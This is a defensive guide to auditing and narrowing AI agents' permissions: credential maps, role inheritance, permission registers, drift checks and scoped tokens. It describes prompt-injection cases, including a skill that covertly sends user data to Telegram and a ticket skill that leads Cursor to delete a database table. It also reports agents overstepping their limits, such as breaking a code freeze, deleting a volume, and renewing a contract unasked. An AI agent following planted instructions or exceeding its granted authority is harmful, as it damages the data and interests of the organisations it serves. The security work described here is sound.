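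An agent added to existing software may have no role of its own. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* points out that such an agent runs as the application and can reach whatever the application can. A team may decide that its agent should never touch production even though the application's service account, which the agent runs under, can write there. Convective, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, says it usually finds the following on a ten-year-old system: a service account created for one integration and now used by six, access for vendors whose contracts have ended, and a shared administrator password from the original build.

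For each tool, the reviewer should record which credential it uses and what that credential allows, because the tool's description can be wrong. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that a user adds to an agent, called deep-work. Its stated purpose is to track work sessions on the user's own machine and chart them. When the user asks for the chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect network settings and the user's command history for sending. A reviewer who relied on the description would have left the outside account off the map.

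An agent's tools also need to be listed together. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gets the combined permissions of every tool the agent has loaded. If one tool reads customer records and another sends email, the attacker can send customer records to anyone.

### Finding the other credentials

The next step is to search for credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. It is best to search from the agent's own account on its own machine, since that shows which files the agent can open. Credentials are usually in configuration files, environment variables, source code and old scripts. A cloud server may also supply credentials over the network to any program running on it, and a search of the disk won't find those.

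In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for such credentials in the public code of 254 MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. After discarding placeholders and examples that could not work, they found hard-coded database credentials in 46 servers (18.1%). The code contained 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which give the database's address as well as the login.

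MCP servers can also give an agent access to the machine they run on. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438, system functions, such as those that start another program, in 1,237, and file functions in 613. Many of these applications need such functions, so the counts don't show how many have more access than they need. But MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little isolation. If the billing agent can direct one of them to open any file, every credential that the server's account can read belongs in $R$.

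Build systems are easy to miss because an agent can use their credentials without seeing them. A company's build system typically holds the credentials for deploying software to production, and it runs whatever code developers give it. An agent that can change that code or the build instructions can make the build system run a command that uses those credentials.

After finding a credential, the reviewer has to establish what it can do. Convective advises ignoring its intended purpose and using the provider's API to "read the actual scope back". PocketOS relied on its token's intended purpose and was wrong about what the token could do. If a provider has no way to look up a token's scope, a cautious reviewer assumes the token can do everything its account can.

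Old credentials accumulate because few organisations have a routine for removing them. Convective cites a Cloud Security Alliance paper in which only 20% of surveyed organisations had a formal process for revoking API keys. Convective recommends revoking any credential that nobody can justify, and doing so before the agent starts work, while failures are still easy to trace to a removed credential. The firm says this takes most of the week and is the step teams skip.

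### Resolving roles and groups

An account's permissions are rarely listed in one place. The billing agent's database login, for example, may get all its table access through roles rather than direct grants, and those roles may belong to other roles.

In PostgreSQL, the INHERIT option on a role membership gives the member the role's privileges automatically. These can pass down through several levels until they reach a membership that lacks the option. The SET option lets the member switch to the role with the command SET ROLE and act with its privileges until it switches back. A login can have either option or both. The system table *pg_auth_members* records each membership, who granted it, and whether the member can grant it to others.

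PostgreSQL has a built-in function, `has_table_privilege`, that checks whether a user holds a given privilege on a given table. Conway, in *Re: has_table_privilege*, a post to a PostgreSQL mailing list, wraps it in a query that tests all eight table privileges at once. For a user called bob and a table called commits, the result shows that bob can read, insert and update rows but cannot delete them. To map the billing agent, an administrator would more likely fix the privileges and go through all the tables:

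```sql
SELECT oid::regclass AS table_name
FROM pg_class
WHERE relkind IN ('r', 'p')
  AND has_table_privilege('billing_agent', oid,
        'INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE');
```

This query lists every table the login can write to, directly or by inheritance, but omits privileges the agent would get by switching roles. If the agent inherits write access to 12 tables and can reach another 28 only through SET ROLE, the query would return 12, and the administrator might mistake that for the total. To find all 40, they would have to run the query again for each role the agent can switch to.

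Functions can give an agent access that the query above doesn't show. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, a new table gives no privileges to the public by default, but every user can run a new function unless someone changes the default. Most functions run with the caller's privileges, so they add nothing to the map. However, a function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's privileges. If an administrator once wrote such a function to correct invoices, the billing agent may be able to use it to change them. The query also leaves out the power to delete a table, because in PostgreSQL that power comes with owning the table and can't be granted separately.

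### Following indirect paths

The results fit together as a graph. Each principal, credential and resource is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another when whoever controls the first can make use of the second. The agent's reachable authority is then everything at the end of a path that starts from the agent:

$$R = \{\,p : \text{agent} \leadsto p\,\}.$$

Three paths from the billing agent might be:

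- billing agent → database login → billing role → 40 billing tables
- billing agent → file on its server → migration token → migration service → 40 billing tables and 25 payroll tables
- billing agent → IT ticket queue → IT agent → staff laptops

Only the path through the database login contributes to $G$, because only that path runs through the agent's assigned identity and roles. The graph shows that narrowing the login left $R$ unchanged because another path leads to the same 40 tables, and that deleting one file would cut that other path.

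The path to the laptops is harder to find because nobody gave the billing agent authority over them. But the billing agent can write tickets, and the IT agent acts on tickets using its own authority. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where information comes from and where it can go. An ordinary access review covers only delegation, so it would miss the connection between the billing agent and the laptops. A reviewer can find it by also tracing the flow of information, asking who reads each thing the agent can write to and what they do as a result. Database tables can create the same kind of connection. If one of the 40 tables holds a list of commands that a nightly process runs as an administrator, write access to that table amounts to administrator access.

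*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a controlled demonstration of such a path by the company Eve Security. A developer asked the coding agent Cursor to do the work in a ticket. Cursor loaded a small skill that the team used for handling tickets, which contained an instruction to delete a table of insurance claims. Cursor had a database connector with permission to do that, so it deleted the table. On a graph, the path runs from anyone who can edit the skill, through the agent, to the database, even if that person has no database account. The article recommends a type of product that would check such actions, so its publisher has a reason to dramatise the risk, but the path doesn't depend on an unusual setup.

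A reviewer can draw the graph before any of the agents run. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes this kind of analysis at the design stage to examine how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine. The aim is to find combinations that call for a redesign, a runtime check or human approval.

Simple reachability can overstate what an agent could do, because it assumes each arrow works on its own. A database password is useless without a network connection to the database, and the IT agent may refuse a strange ticket or need a manager's approval. The reviewer can note such conditions on the arrows, and keep an arrow when in doubt. The graph can also understate the danger, because it omits any token that nobody has found. $R$ as drawn is therefore an estimate, and new discoveries will mostly enlarge it. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations of agents should cover both what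 an agent did and what unauthorized effects remained possible. A company can't determine $R$ from a year of logs that show no misuse, because the logs only provide evidence about $U$.

### Comparing the map with the logs

The logs for the billing agent's tables have to come from the database. PostgreSQL counts the writes to each table, but the counts don't show which account made them. It can also log every statement that changes data, along with the user's name, but only if an administrator turns this on. A company that starts mapping today may therefore have to collect logs for 90 days before it has the evidence it needs.

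AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that turns logs into a proposed cloud permissions policy. An administrator picks a role and a period of up to 90 days. The tool reads the account's CloudTrail logs, which record requests to AWS services, and drafts a policy containing the actions the role used. The administrator replaces the draft's placeholders with the names of particular resources, adds or removes permissions, and attaches the policy to the role in place of the broader one. AWS recommends the tool as a baseline for agents' roles.

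The draft can leave out permissions that the agent needs. The 90-day limit excludes most year-end jobs, and AWS advises administrators to choose the shortest period they can so that the draft generates faster, which is poor advice for an agent with rare duties. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists further limits of 100,000 log files and 25 gigabytes of data per draft, which a busy account could reach well before 90 days. The tool also does not identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading or writing a file in Amazon's S3 storage. For some services, it reports only that the role used the service and leaves the administrator to choose the actions.

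The draft also omits `iam:PassRole`, because CloudTrail doesn't track it. This AWS permission lets its holder act indirectly by handing a role to a service, which then acts with that role's permissions. If the billing agent needs `iam:PassRole` to start its monthly report, a policy based only on the logs will break the report. If the agent has the permission but doesn't need it, the logs won't show whether it ever used this route, which is one of the more powerful ones available to it.

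The draft can also include too much. The tool reviews all the events in the log, including requests that AWS refused, so the proposed permissions could include an action the agent wasn't allowed to take. This is more likely with agents than with ordinary programs, because agents try things. Successful requests don't prove that the agent needed the access either, since some models pick needlessly powerful tools. If the billing agent has been correcting the ledger with SQL when it could have called the refund function, the logs will show regular ledger updates, and a policy built from them will permanently allow those updates.

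The list of permissions an agent needs therefore has to come from its task. For the billing agent, someone would ask the billing manager and the accountants what happens at the end of the month and the year, during an audit, and after an outage that leads to thousands of refunds. They would then check each answer against the logs. They would need to explain any permission in the logs that matches no part of the task, and test any part of the task that doesn't appear in the logs before anyone removes access.

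Granting too few permissions can lead to granting too many later. When the year-end job fails on 31 December, whoever is on duty will be tempted to restore the old role with all 40 tables, and nobody may remember to narrow it again. AWS's list of common mistakes includes expanding an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating, then never revoking the added permissions.

### How much excess have researchers measured?

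The published measurements mostly use public code and consumer products, since few companies would let researchers map their live systems. Each measurement compares only some of the four sets.

Ma and colleagues compared the database privileges listed in MCP servers' setup instructions with the SQL operations in the servers' code. They started from 10,862 servers in two public collections, identified 272 that used SQL databases, and obtained the code of 254. They classified both privileges and operations as reading, writing, or administration. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions listed a higher class of privilege than the code appeared to need. For 47, the instructions listed complete control of the database, but 31 of those servers contained only commands to read and add rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account, which can do anything in the database, although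 the code only read three tables of metadata.

Three classes are a coarse measure. The billing agent needs to write to four tables and can write to 40, but both its need and its access fall into the writing class, so the study would find no excess. Cases like this make the 81.5% figure too low. On the other hand, some servers offer a general tool that runs whatever SQL the model composes. These servers may need more access than the commands in their code suggest, so the study may overstate their excess. The study also measures only the access that the instructions request, and a careful administrator can create a narrower account. It is good evidence of what a company gets if it follows the instructions, as most probably do.

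In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined connectors, which ChatGPT and Claude use to reach services such as Gmail. A connector asks the user for OAuth scopes, each of which allows a set of operations, such as reading or deleting a message. The researchers listed the operations each connector offered, then used an optimisation program to find the least sensitive combination of scopes that would cover them, treating a scope as more sensitive if it allowed more operations. Six of the nine connectors they compared had asked for more access than necessary.

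| Connector | Methods allowed by the scopes requested | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors were presented as read-only, but their scopes also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's extra access to Google Drive came from an optional scope. This information is a year old, and either company may have changed its connectors since.

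Even the smallest sufficient set of scopes is not the same as $N$, because Google decides which scopes exist. A connector that needs a few Gmail methods may have to accept 32. The calculation also assumes that each tool does what its specification states, and deep-work did not. It always produces an answer, even when there may be no single best one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues settle such cases by assigning costs to the scopes but do not discuss whether the lowest-cost combination is unique.

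Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes. Commercial models found the smallest sufficient set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. Newer models may well do better, but the optimisation program works without one, and there is little reason to use a model where a provider publishes which methods each scope allows.

Wu and colleagues measured what skills do when they run. Their system, SkillScope, draws a graph of the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It writes user requests that should trigger each suspicious action, then runs the skill twice on the same request in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed. The action counts as over-privileged if a language model judges that the request did not authorize it or that the task still succeeded without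 it.

The researchers applied this to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. Most of these came from the written instructions, while scripts were responsible in 1,498 skills. The 9.6% is not directly comparable to the 81.5% for database servers. The researchers counted a skill only if it actually took an unnecessary or unauthorized action, so they measured $U \setminus N$, whereas Ma and colleagues counted access that might never have been used.

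One check of SkillScope suggests that 9.6% is too high, but another supports it. On 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 good ones. If it made errors at those rates across all 68,312 skills, many of its findings would be false alarms and the true share would be only about 4%. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 skills that the system had flagged in the marketplaces and estimated that about 94% of such findings were right, which would put the true share at 9% or more. The higher figure is more likely because the second check is more direct and six false alarms in a hundred is a small number to extrapolate from.

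Revoking an action because it was excessive for one request can break another request that needs it. When Wu and colleagues removed the excessive actions they had confirmed, the skills could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. Sending a report to a colleague, for example, is excessive when the user wants it only on screen but necessary when the user asks for it to be sent. When the researchers instead made each action conditional on the user's request, all 249 tasks succeeded, though about 11% of the excessive actions were still allowed. $N$ is therefore specific to a task, and an agent with several jobs has a separate set for each. The billing agent's four tables are the union of these sets over a whole year, and on most days it needs fewer.

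### How long the map stays accurate

A map shows what an agent could do on the day it was made. *MCP-38* describes how permissions accumulate as a server develops, because developers request additional scopes for new features but don't give up the old ones when they remove a feature. A vendor can add permissions in an update without anyone at the company changing a setting.

Entire servers also appear and disappear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports four searches for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. One search confirmed 464 servers. The next, three days later, confirmed 296. Of the earlier 464, 193 (41.6%) were missing, so at least 25 of the 296 had not been in the previous set. The searches themselves may account for some of the difference, and a company's internal servers are presumably more stable than public experiments. Even so, an annual inventory would miss many changes.

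AWS recommends reviewing agents' permissions every quarter. That schedule suits the parts of the mapping that need people, such as asking the accountants what happens in December. A script can query the databases, search for credentials and look up token scopes every night, and whenever someone adds a tool or changes a role. An administrator then has to read only the differences from the previous run. For the billing agent, the run on the night after the contractor's migration would have produced one new line, for a file containing a token.

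## What should the written record of permissions contain?

The permission register is the maintained record of decisions to grant an agent access, with one entry for each grant. It is needed because a map of what an agent can access doesn't show whether anyone decided it should have that access. For example, if the billing agent can write to the table of customer credits, a reviewer can't tell from the database whether the finance director agreed to this or a developer copied the permission from an old script.

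For many of an agent's actions, granting permission is the only decision a person makes. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

### An entry for refunds

The entry that lets the billing agent write refunds might look like this:

| Field | Refund write |
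|---|---|
| Agent and version | Billing agent, release 3.2 (fixed model, instructions, tools and harness) |
| Identity | Database login `billing_agent`, which no other program uses |
| System and environment | Billing database, production |
| Operation | Insert rows; no updates or deletions |
| Resource limits | The `refunds` table, for customers with an open billing ticket |
| Argument limits | One invoice per refund; at most the invoice amount or $1,000, whichever is lower; $5,000 a day in total; original payment card only |
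| Purpose | Repay customers whom the company has overcharged |
| Data exposed | Names and invoices, to the agent and the company that runs its model |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, until the nightly payment run; after that, only if the customer returns the money |
| Approval | A billing supervisor approves any refund over $200 |
| Grant owner | Ruth Hallam, finance director |
| Start, review, expiry | 1 October, 1 December and 31 December 2026 |
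| Evidence | On 28 September the system refused a $1,001 refund, a refund without a ticket, and a change to an existing row. Daily total not yet tested |

The recorded version has to cover both the model and the harness, which is the layer around the model that handles such things as planning and tool use. The Australian Signals Directorate calls it the "orchestration layer". A new harness can change an agent's behavior even if the model stays the same. If the entry named only "the billing agent", with no version, nobody could tell whether September's tests applied to the software running in December.

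Without the identity field, a script has no account to look up, and an investigator may not be able to interpret the logs. Microsoft describes teams that never decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorized the action or under what role. The system, environment, operation and resource fields prevent vague entries such as "access to the billing database", which could mean one table or 40, in staging or production.

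Argument limits restrict the values in a request, such as an amount or a recipient. A limit on each refund isn't enough, because an agent can make many requests. If refunds of up to $200 don't need a supervisor's approval, an agent issuing one per second could pay out $720,000 in an hour. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop it after 25 refunds.

A stated purpose covers cases that the other limits miss. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Without a stated purpose, a reviewer would have no grounds for calling the payment unauthorized.

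The record should list the data an agent can read, even if the agent only reads or drafts. OpenAI points out that a person who approves each outgoing message can stop a bad one, but cannot undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records. Reviewers tend to skip the data field for these agents because reading changes nothing. Whether an action can be undone also affects how much approval it needs, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. If the approval field is blank, the agent may end up making that decision.

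A grant without an owner tends to outlive its purpose. According to it-daily's *What CISOs Should Avoid Now*, when a project ends or a contractor leaves, usually "nothing happens" to the agent, which keeps running with the same privileges. Such a grant can also cause legal trouble under Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which concerns companies' controls over their financial reporting. *Control 2.26*, a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's identity service for agents, treats an agent with no named owner and no time limit as a gap in those controls.

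The evidence field matters most when everyone is sure what a credential can do. If PocketOS had kept a register, the entry for its Railway token would probably have wrongly read "add and remove custom domains". To find the error, someone would have had to create an empty volume and try to delete it with the token. OpenAI likewise recommends testing a limit at the system it protects and keeping evidence of what the test attempted and what happened. The refund entry shows that the daily total is untested, so Hallam can see that the limit may not be enforced.

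### Entries for filings and group changes

| Field | Regulatory filing | Group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Billing agent, release 3.2 | Billing agent, release 3.2 |
| Identity | Account `billing-reports` on the filing site | Directory account `billing-agent-groups` |
| System and environment | Regulator's filing site, production (no test version exists) | Staff directory, production |
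| Operation | Submit a report | Add or remove a member |
| Resource limits | The monthly billing report | Groups `billing-desk` and `billing-read-only` |
| Argument limits | One report a month, for the month just ended; totals must match the billing database | One person per request, from the current billing staff; five changes a day |
| Purpose | Meet the company's monthly reporting duty | Give staff access when they join the billing desk and remove it when they leave |
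| Data exposed | Monthly totals, to the regulator | Every ticket and invoice the group can open, to the new member |
| Can it be undone? | No; the company can file a correction, but the regulator keeps the original | Yes for the membership; no for anything the member has read |
| Approval | A compliance officer approves every report | The billing manager approves every addition |
| Grant owner | Colin Brandt, head of compliance | Maria Teller, head of IT security |
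| Start, review, expiry | 1 October 2026, 1 February and 31 March 2027 | 1 October, 15 November and 31 December 2026 |
| Evidence | On 29 September a practice site that the company built refused a second report for the same month. Real site untested | On 30 September the directory refused to add a test user to the payroll group |

The evidence for the filing is weaker than the evidence for the refund, because the company could test the filing only on its own imitation of the regulator's site. Brandt can still renew the grant, but should know this before renewing it. The data field in the group entry lists what the new member can read, because the agent itself reads nothing when it adds someone.

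The three entries use three accounts. If Teller revokes the directory account, refunds and filings continue.

### Recording what the agent may not do

Suppose that in September a manager asked for the billing agent to handle the finance and payroll groups as well, and Teller refused. The register should include the refusal:

```yaml
rule: prohibit
agent: billing agent, any release
operation: add a member
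groups: [finance, payroll]
reason: members can see salaries and bank details
decided_by: Maria Teller
decided_on: 2026-09-25
review: 2027-03-25
tested: 2026-09-30
```

The register should also record refusals, even though the agent should have only the permissions granted there. Otherwise, a missing entry can mean either that someone refused the permission or that nobody thought of it. If the manager asks again in the spring, while Teller is on leave, a colleague who finds nothing in the register may well say yes.

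A prohibition also guards against later grants that are too broad. Someone might give the agent a role that covers all staff groups without noticing that payroll is one of them. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so the agent still couldn't access payroll. PostgreSQL has no equivalent command because its permissions only add up, so the company has to keep checking that the forbidden action fails. Testers can use the written prohibition to decide what to try.

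The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, along with deny lists and safety policies in the APIs. An agent could still break a rule that exists only in its instructions, as Replit's agent broke Lemkin's code freeze.

### Comparing the register with live permissions

A company can keep the register as text files in a version-control system. To raise the refund limit, someone edits the file, the grant owner approves the edit, and a program applies it to the live system. The history then shows who raised the limit, when and why. The agent must not be able to edit these files or approve changes to them, because it could otherwise raise its own limit.

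People will still change live permissions by hand, especially during an outage. A script therefore needs to compare the two regularly. Let $D$ be the permissions documented in the register and $G$, as before, the agent's effective permissions. The script reports

$$G \setminus D \quad \text{and} \quad D \setminus G,$$

which are the permissions that are live but undocumented and those that are documented but not live. On the first run, a register that documents only the four tables the billing agent needs would produce a line for each of the other 36 it can write to. Once an administrator has dealt with those, a typical report is much shorter:

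```text
Billing agent: permission drift, 14 November 2026, 02:00

Live but not in the register
  1. UPDATE on table invoices (first seen tonight)
In the register but not live
  2. INSERT on table year_end_totals (missing since tonight)
Different limits
  3. Largest refund: register $1,000, live $10,000
Changed tools
  4. Ticket connector 2.5 has a new action: delete ticket
```

The administrator revokes the permission to update invoices, then finds out where it came from and checks the logs for any invoices the agent changed while it had the permission. Perhaps an engineer added the permission the previous evening to clear a backlog. If the agent needs it, Hallam can approve a new entry with an expiry date. A company that routinely edits the register to match the database, because that is quicker, ends up with a record of whatever people happened to do.

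The administrator restores the missing permission because the year-end job would fail in December without it. The refund limit looks like a typing error, so the administrator corrects it and searches for refunds above $1,000 issued since the previous night's run. The new connector action stays blocked until someone reviews it, as OpenAI recommends for any action that an update adds.

The script could revoke undocumented permissions automatically, but this would sometimes undo an emergency repair, so some companies will prefer to have it alert the person on duty. A nightly comparison also misses any permission that someone adds and removes between runs, which is a reason to log every privilege change as well, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

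### Review and expiry

Live permissions can match the register and still be wrong because the agent or its work has changed. The same agencies describe a company that approved broad access for its procurement agent at deployment and never reviewed it. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can modify contracts and approve payments.

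Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions can grow gradually. A team gives an agent a broad read role because its first task is only to find faults. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the faults too, and adds broader permissions than necessary instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends requiring new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

A new model also calls for a review, even if the permissions stay the same. Yang and colleagues found large differences in how often models picked needlessly powerful tools, so access that was tolerable with one model may be risky with another. Companies that release a new version every week can't hold a meeting for each one, but they could rerun the recorded tests automatically and involve the grant owner only when a test fails or when the model, the tools or the task has changed.

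Expiry covers changes that nobody notices. Microsoft says temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice". Writing a date in a file isn't enough, because that doesn't revoke the access. PostgreSQL can set an expiry date for a login's password but not for its permission to write to a table, so the company needs a scheduled job that revokes the permission on 31 December.

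If Brandt misses the reminder in March, the agent loses the right to file, and the company may miss a legal deadline. The reminder should therefore also go to a deputy, and someone should know how to file the report by hand. Renewing grants automatically would be a mistake, because the record would then show completed reviews in which nobody made a decision. Access-review software can often do this by approving whatever a reviewer ignores.

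### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies that wrote it want organisations to keep a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorized roles, to compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it.

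This registry mainly controls which agents may connect, while a permission register also records what each agent may do once connected. The guidance covers many of those details in separate recommendations. For example, the agencies want permissions limited to the exact resources, operations and timeframes a task needs, and they want delegations to have expiry timers and a record of who granted what.

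The agencies' guidance doesn't mention limits on amounts or recipients. The agencies ask organisations to define risk ownership in their policies, but not to name a person for each permission granted. They also recommend testing safeguards, but not recording a result for each limit. A company could follow the guidance closely and still not know who agreed to a $1,000 refund limit or whether the limit works. Even with a complete entry in the record, a regulatory filing is still not the kind of low-risk task for which the agencies recommend agents.

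A data classification scheme would improve the register's data field. A person can understand an entry such as "names and invoices", but a fixed label such as "confidential" is more useful to a script, which could then flag any agent that can both read confidential data and send email. *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, includes a guide to classifying and handling data, along with a set of controls and a secure-by-default checklist.

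IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that Australia's Information Security Manual added fine-grained permissions for AI in December 2025 and, in March 2026, made boards or executive committees responsible for ensuring that AI is secure and under human supervision. A board can't judge individual refund limits, so it still needs someone like Hallam to be accountable for them.

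Practitioners recommend something closer to a register of agents. OpenAI's checklist covers each agent's accountable owner, business purpose, reachable systems and data, and possible actions. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) lists similar fields and adds an expiry date. Both describe one record per agent, which is easier to maintain but suits the billing agent poorly, because its refunds and filings have different owners and consequences.

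### Will anyone read it?

A company with 200 agents and eight grants per agent would have 1,600 entries. At five minutes per entry, each quarterly review would take 133 hours, and by the second quarter people would be approving entries without reading them. It-daily warns that if registration is too cumbersome, business teams will find ways around it, leaving some agents unregistered.

Lawyers have a different reason to want the register. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to "build defensible records of risk mitigation" because regulators will expect more of them. That is sensible, but it can also encourage people to write the register for an auditor and then forget it. The agencies, OpenAI and Microsoft offer no data on whether organisations with registers have fewer incidents.

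The best answer to the objection is to have software do most of the reading. A script can check eight of the thirteen fields against live systems: the agent's version, identity, environment, operation, resource limits, argument limits, dates, and test evidence, which it can refresh by rerunning the tests. This requires the company to write the limits in a form a script can compare.

A script can partly check four more fields. It can confirm that Hallam still works for the company and that a $201 refund waits for a supervisor, but not that Hallam pays attention to refunds or that the supervisor looks at this one before approving it. It can compare data labels, if someone has labelled the data correctly. It can also rehearse reversing a refund before the payment run, but it can't get money back from a customer. Only the purpose field depends entirely on human judgment.

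Companies can also write fewer entries. One shared entry could cover every agent that reads public help articles, while anything that writes, sends or exposes confidential data gets its own. Hallam would then have a handful of grants to review each quarter. For the refund grant, she would see its purpose, the amount paid, the requests the system refused and any test that failed. The grant would end unless she renewed it.

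## How narrow can an agent's credentials be made?

The register entry for refunds limits the billing agent to one invoice at a time, for customers with an open ticket. The agent's database password has neither limit and works for every customer, at any hour, from any machine that can connect to the database, until someone changes it. A company can replace the password with a credential that expires in minutes, works for only one customer and is of little use if stolen, but only if the system receiving the credential can check those limits.

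### Whose identity does the agent use?

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. Ana Ruiz, a billing clerk at the fictional company, might give the agent her password or run it on her laptop under her account. The agent can then do everything Ana can, every log shows its actions under Ana's name, and an administrator can't cut off the agent without cutting off Ana too. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post, criticises this practice, especially in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who carried out a transaction.

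An agent with its own service identity appears in the log under its own name, and an administrator can limit or revoke its access separately. This suits work that no particular person requests, such as the monthly report. It works less well when many people can give the agent instructions, because its account has to cover whatever any of them might properly ask for. An intern who can't change group membership could ask the billing agent to do it, and the directory would check only the agent's account and leave the intern's name out of its log.

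The agent can also have its own identity and carry proof of the user it acts for. If $P_a$ is what the agent may do and $P_u$ is what the user may do, the service allows only

$$P_a \cap P_u.$$

The intern's request now fails because the intern lacks the permission. This prevents the simplest form of the confused deputy problem, though an instruction hidden in an email could still cause the agent to misuse the authority of whoever asked it to read the email.

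| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Log entry for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Everything Ana can do | `ana.ruiz` created refund 5512 |
| Its own identity | Everything the company allows the agent, whoever asks | `billing-agent` created refund 5512 |
| Its own identity, with proof of the user | Only what both the agent and Ana may do | `billing-agent`, for `ana.ruiz`, created refund 5512 |

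An investigator needs more than these names. Microsoft also recommends logging the role the agent used, its effective scope, the resource, the action, the time, and an identifier that links the agent's request to the resulting log entries in other systems.

An agent can't always prove that a user is behind its request. When a ticket arrives at three in the morning, the billing agent isn't acting for an employee and has to rely on its own authority. But its request can still include the customer number from the ticket, so that the refund service rejects a refund to anyone else.

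### Replacing a password with short-lived tokens

A static key doesn't prove who is using it. Most OAuth tokens have the same weakness. They are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, but they can at least expire quickly. An agent typically gets one as follows:

1. The program around the model proves its identity to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. It asks for a token for one service, with a scope such as `refunds:create`.
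3. The authorization server checks whether the agent may have that scope and returns a signed token with an expiry time.
4. The refund service checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope on every call.

AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. If the contractor's migration token had lasted an hour, it would have expired before anyone found it on the billing agent's server. Expiry gives much less protection against misuse of a fresh token. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would still have left enough time for it.

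Revocation also takes time. Many services verify a token's signature without checking with the authorization server whether the token has been revoked. If Maria Teller revokes the agent's access at 10:05, a token that expires at 10:15 may keep working until then.

Permissions can be temporary too. Microsoft advises companies to keep an agent's identity stable so that they can manage it over time, and to add higher privileges only for the workflow that needs them. An administrator could give the billing agent access to the year-end table for one day in December, so that the year-end job can run without the agent holding unused access for the rest of the year.

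### Passing on authority, and narrowing it

An agent needs a safe way to show that it acts for Ana. If Ana's own token simply passes from program to program, each of them can pose as Ana. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, lets the agent trade that token for a different one. The agent sends Ana's token and its own credential to the authorization server, which checks that this agent may act for Ana. The server then issues a token with contents like these:

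```json
{
  "sub": "ana.ruiz",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

The `sub` field identifies Ana, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. Only the service named in `aud` should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The standard permits a token without `act`, but then the log would again show only Ana's name, so the company should configure the server to include `act`.

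Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and each transfer is a chance to hand over too much. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, require that each hop can only narrow authority. If $C_i$ is the set of actions that the $i$-th agent in the chain may take, then

$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i.$$

Suppose the billing agent is working on a ticket from customer 4471, who reports paying an invoice twice. It asks a second agent, the payment checker, to look for the duplicate. The two tokens might allow

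$$C_1 = \{\text{read invoices of 4471},\ \text{read payments of 4471},\ \text{refund 4471}\},$$

$$C_2 = \{\text{read payments of 4471}\}.$$

Customers write payment references, so one could contain an instruction that hijacks the checker. With $C_2$, the checker can't refund anyone or read customer 5120's payments. The billing agent couldn't grant access to those payments if asked, because $C_1$ doesn't include it.

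The rule leaves three gaps. It permits $C_2 = C_1$, so a developer can pass on every permission and still comply. It also covers only delegated authority. If the checker has a standing account that can read every customer's payments, it can use that account regardless of what its token allows. Finally, a hijacked checker can report a duplicate payment that never happened, and the billing agent will then issue the refund with its own valid token.

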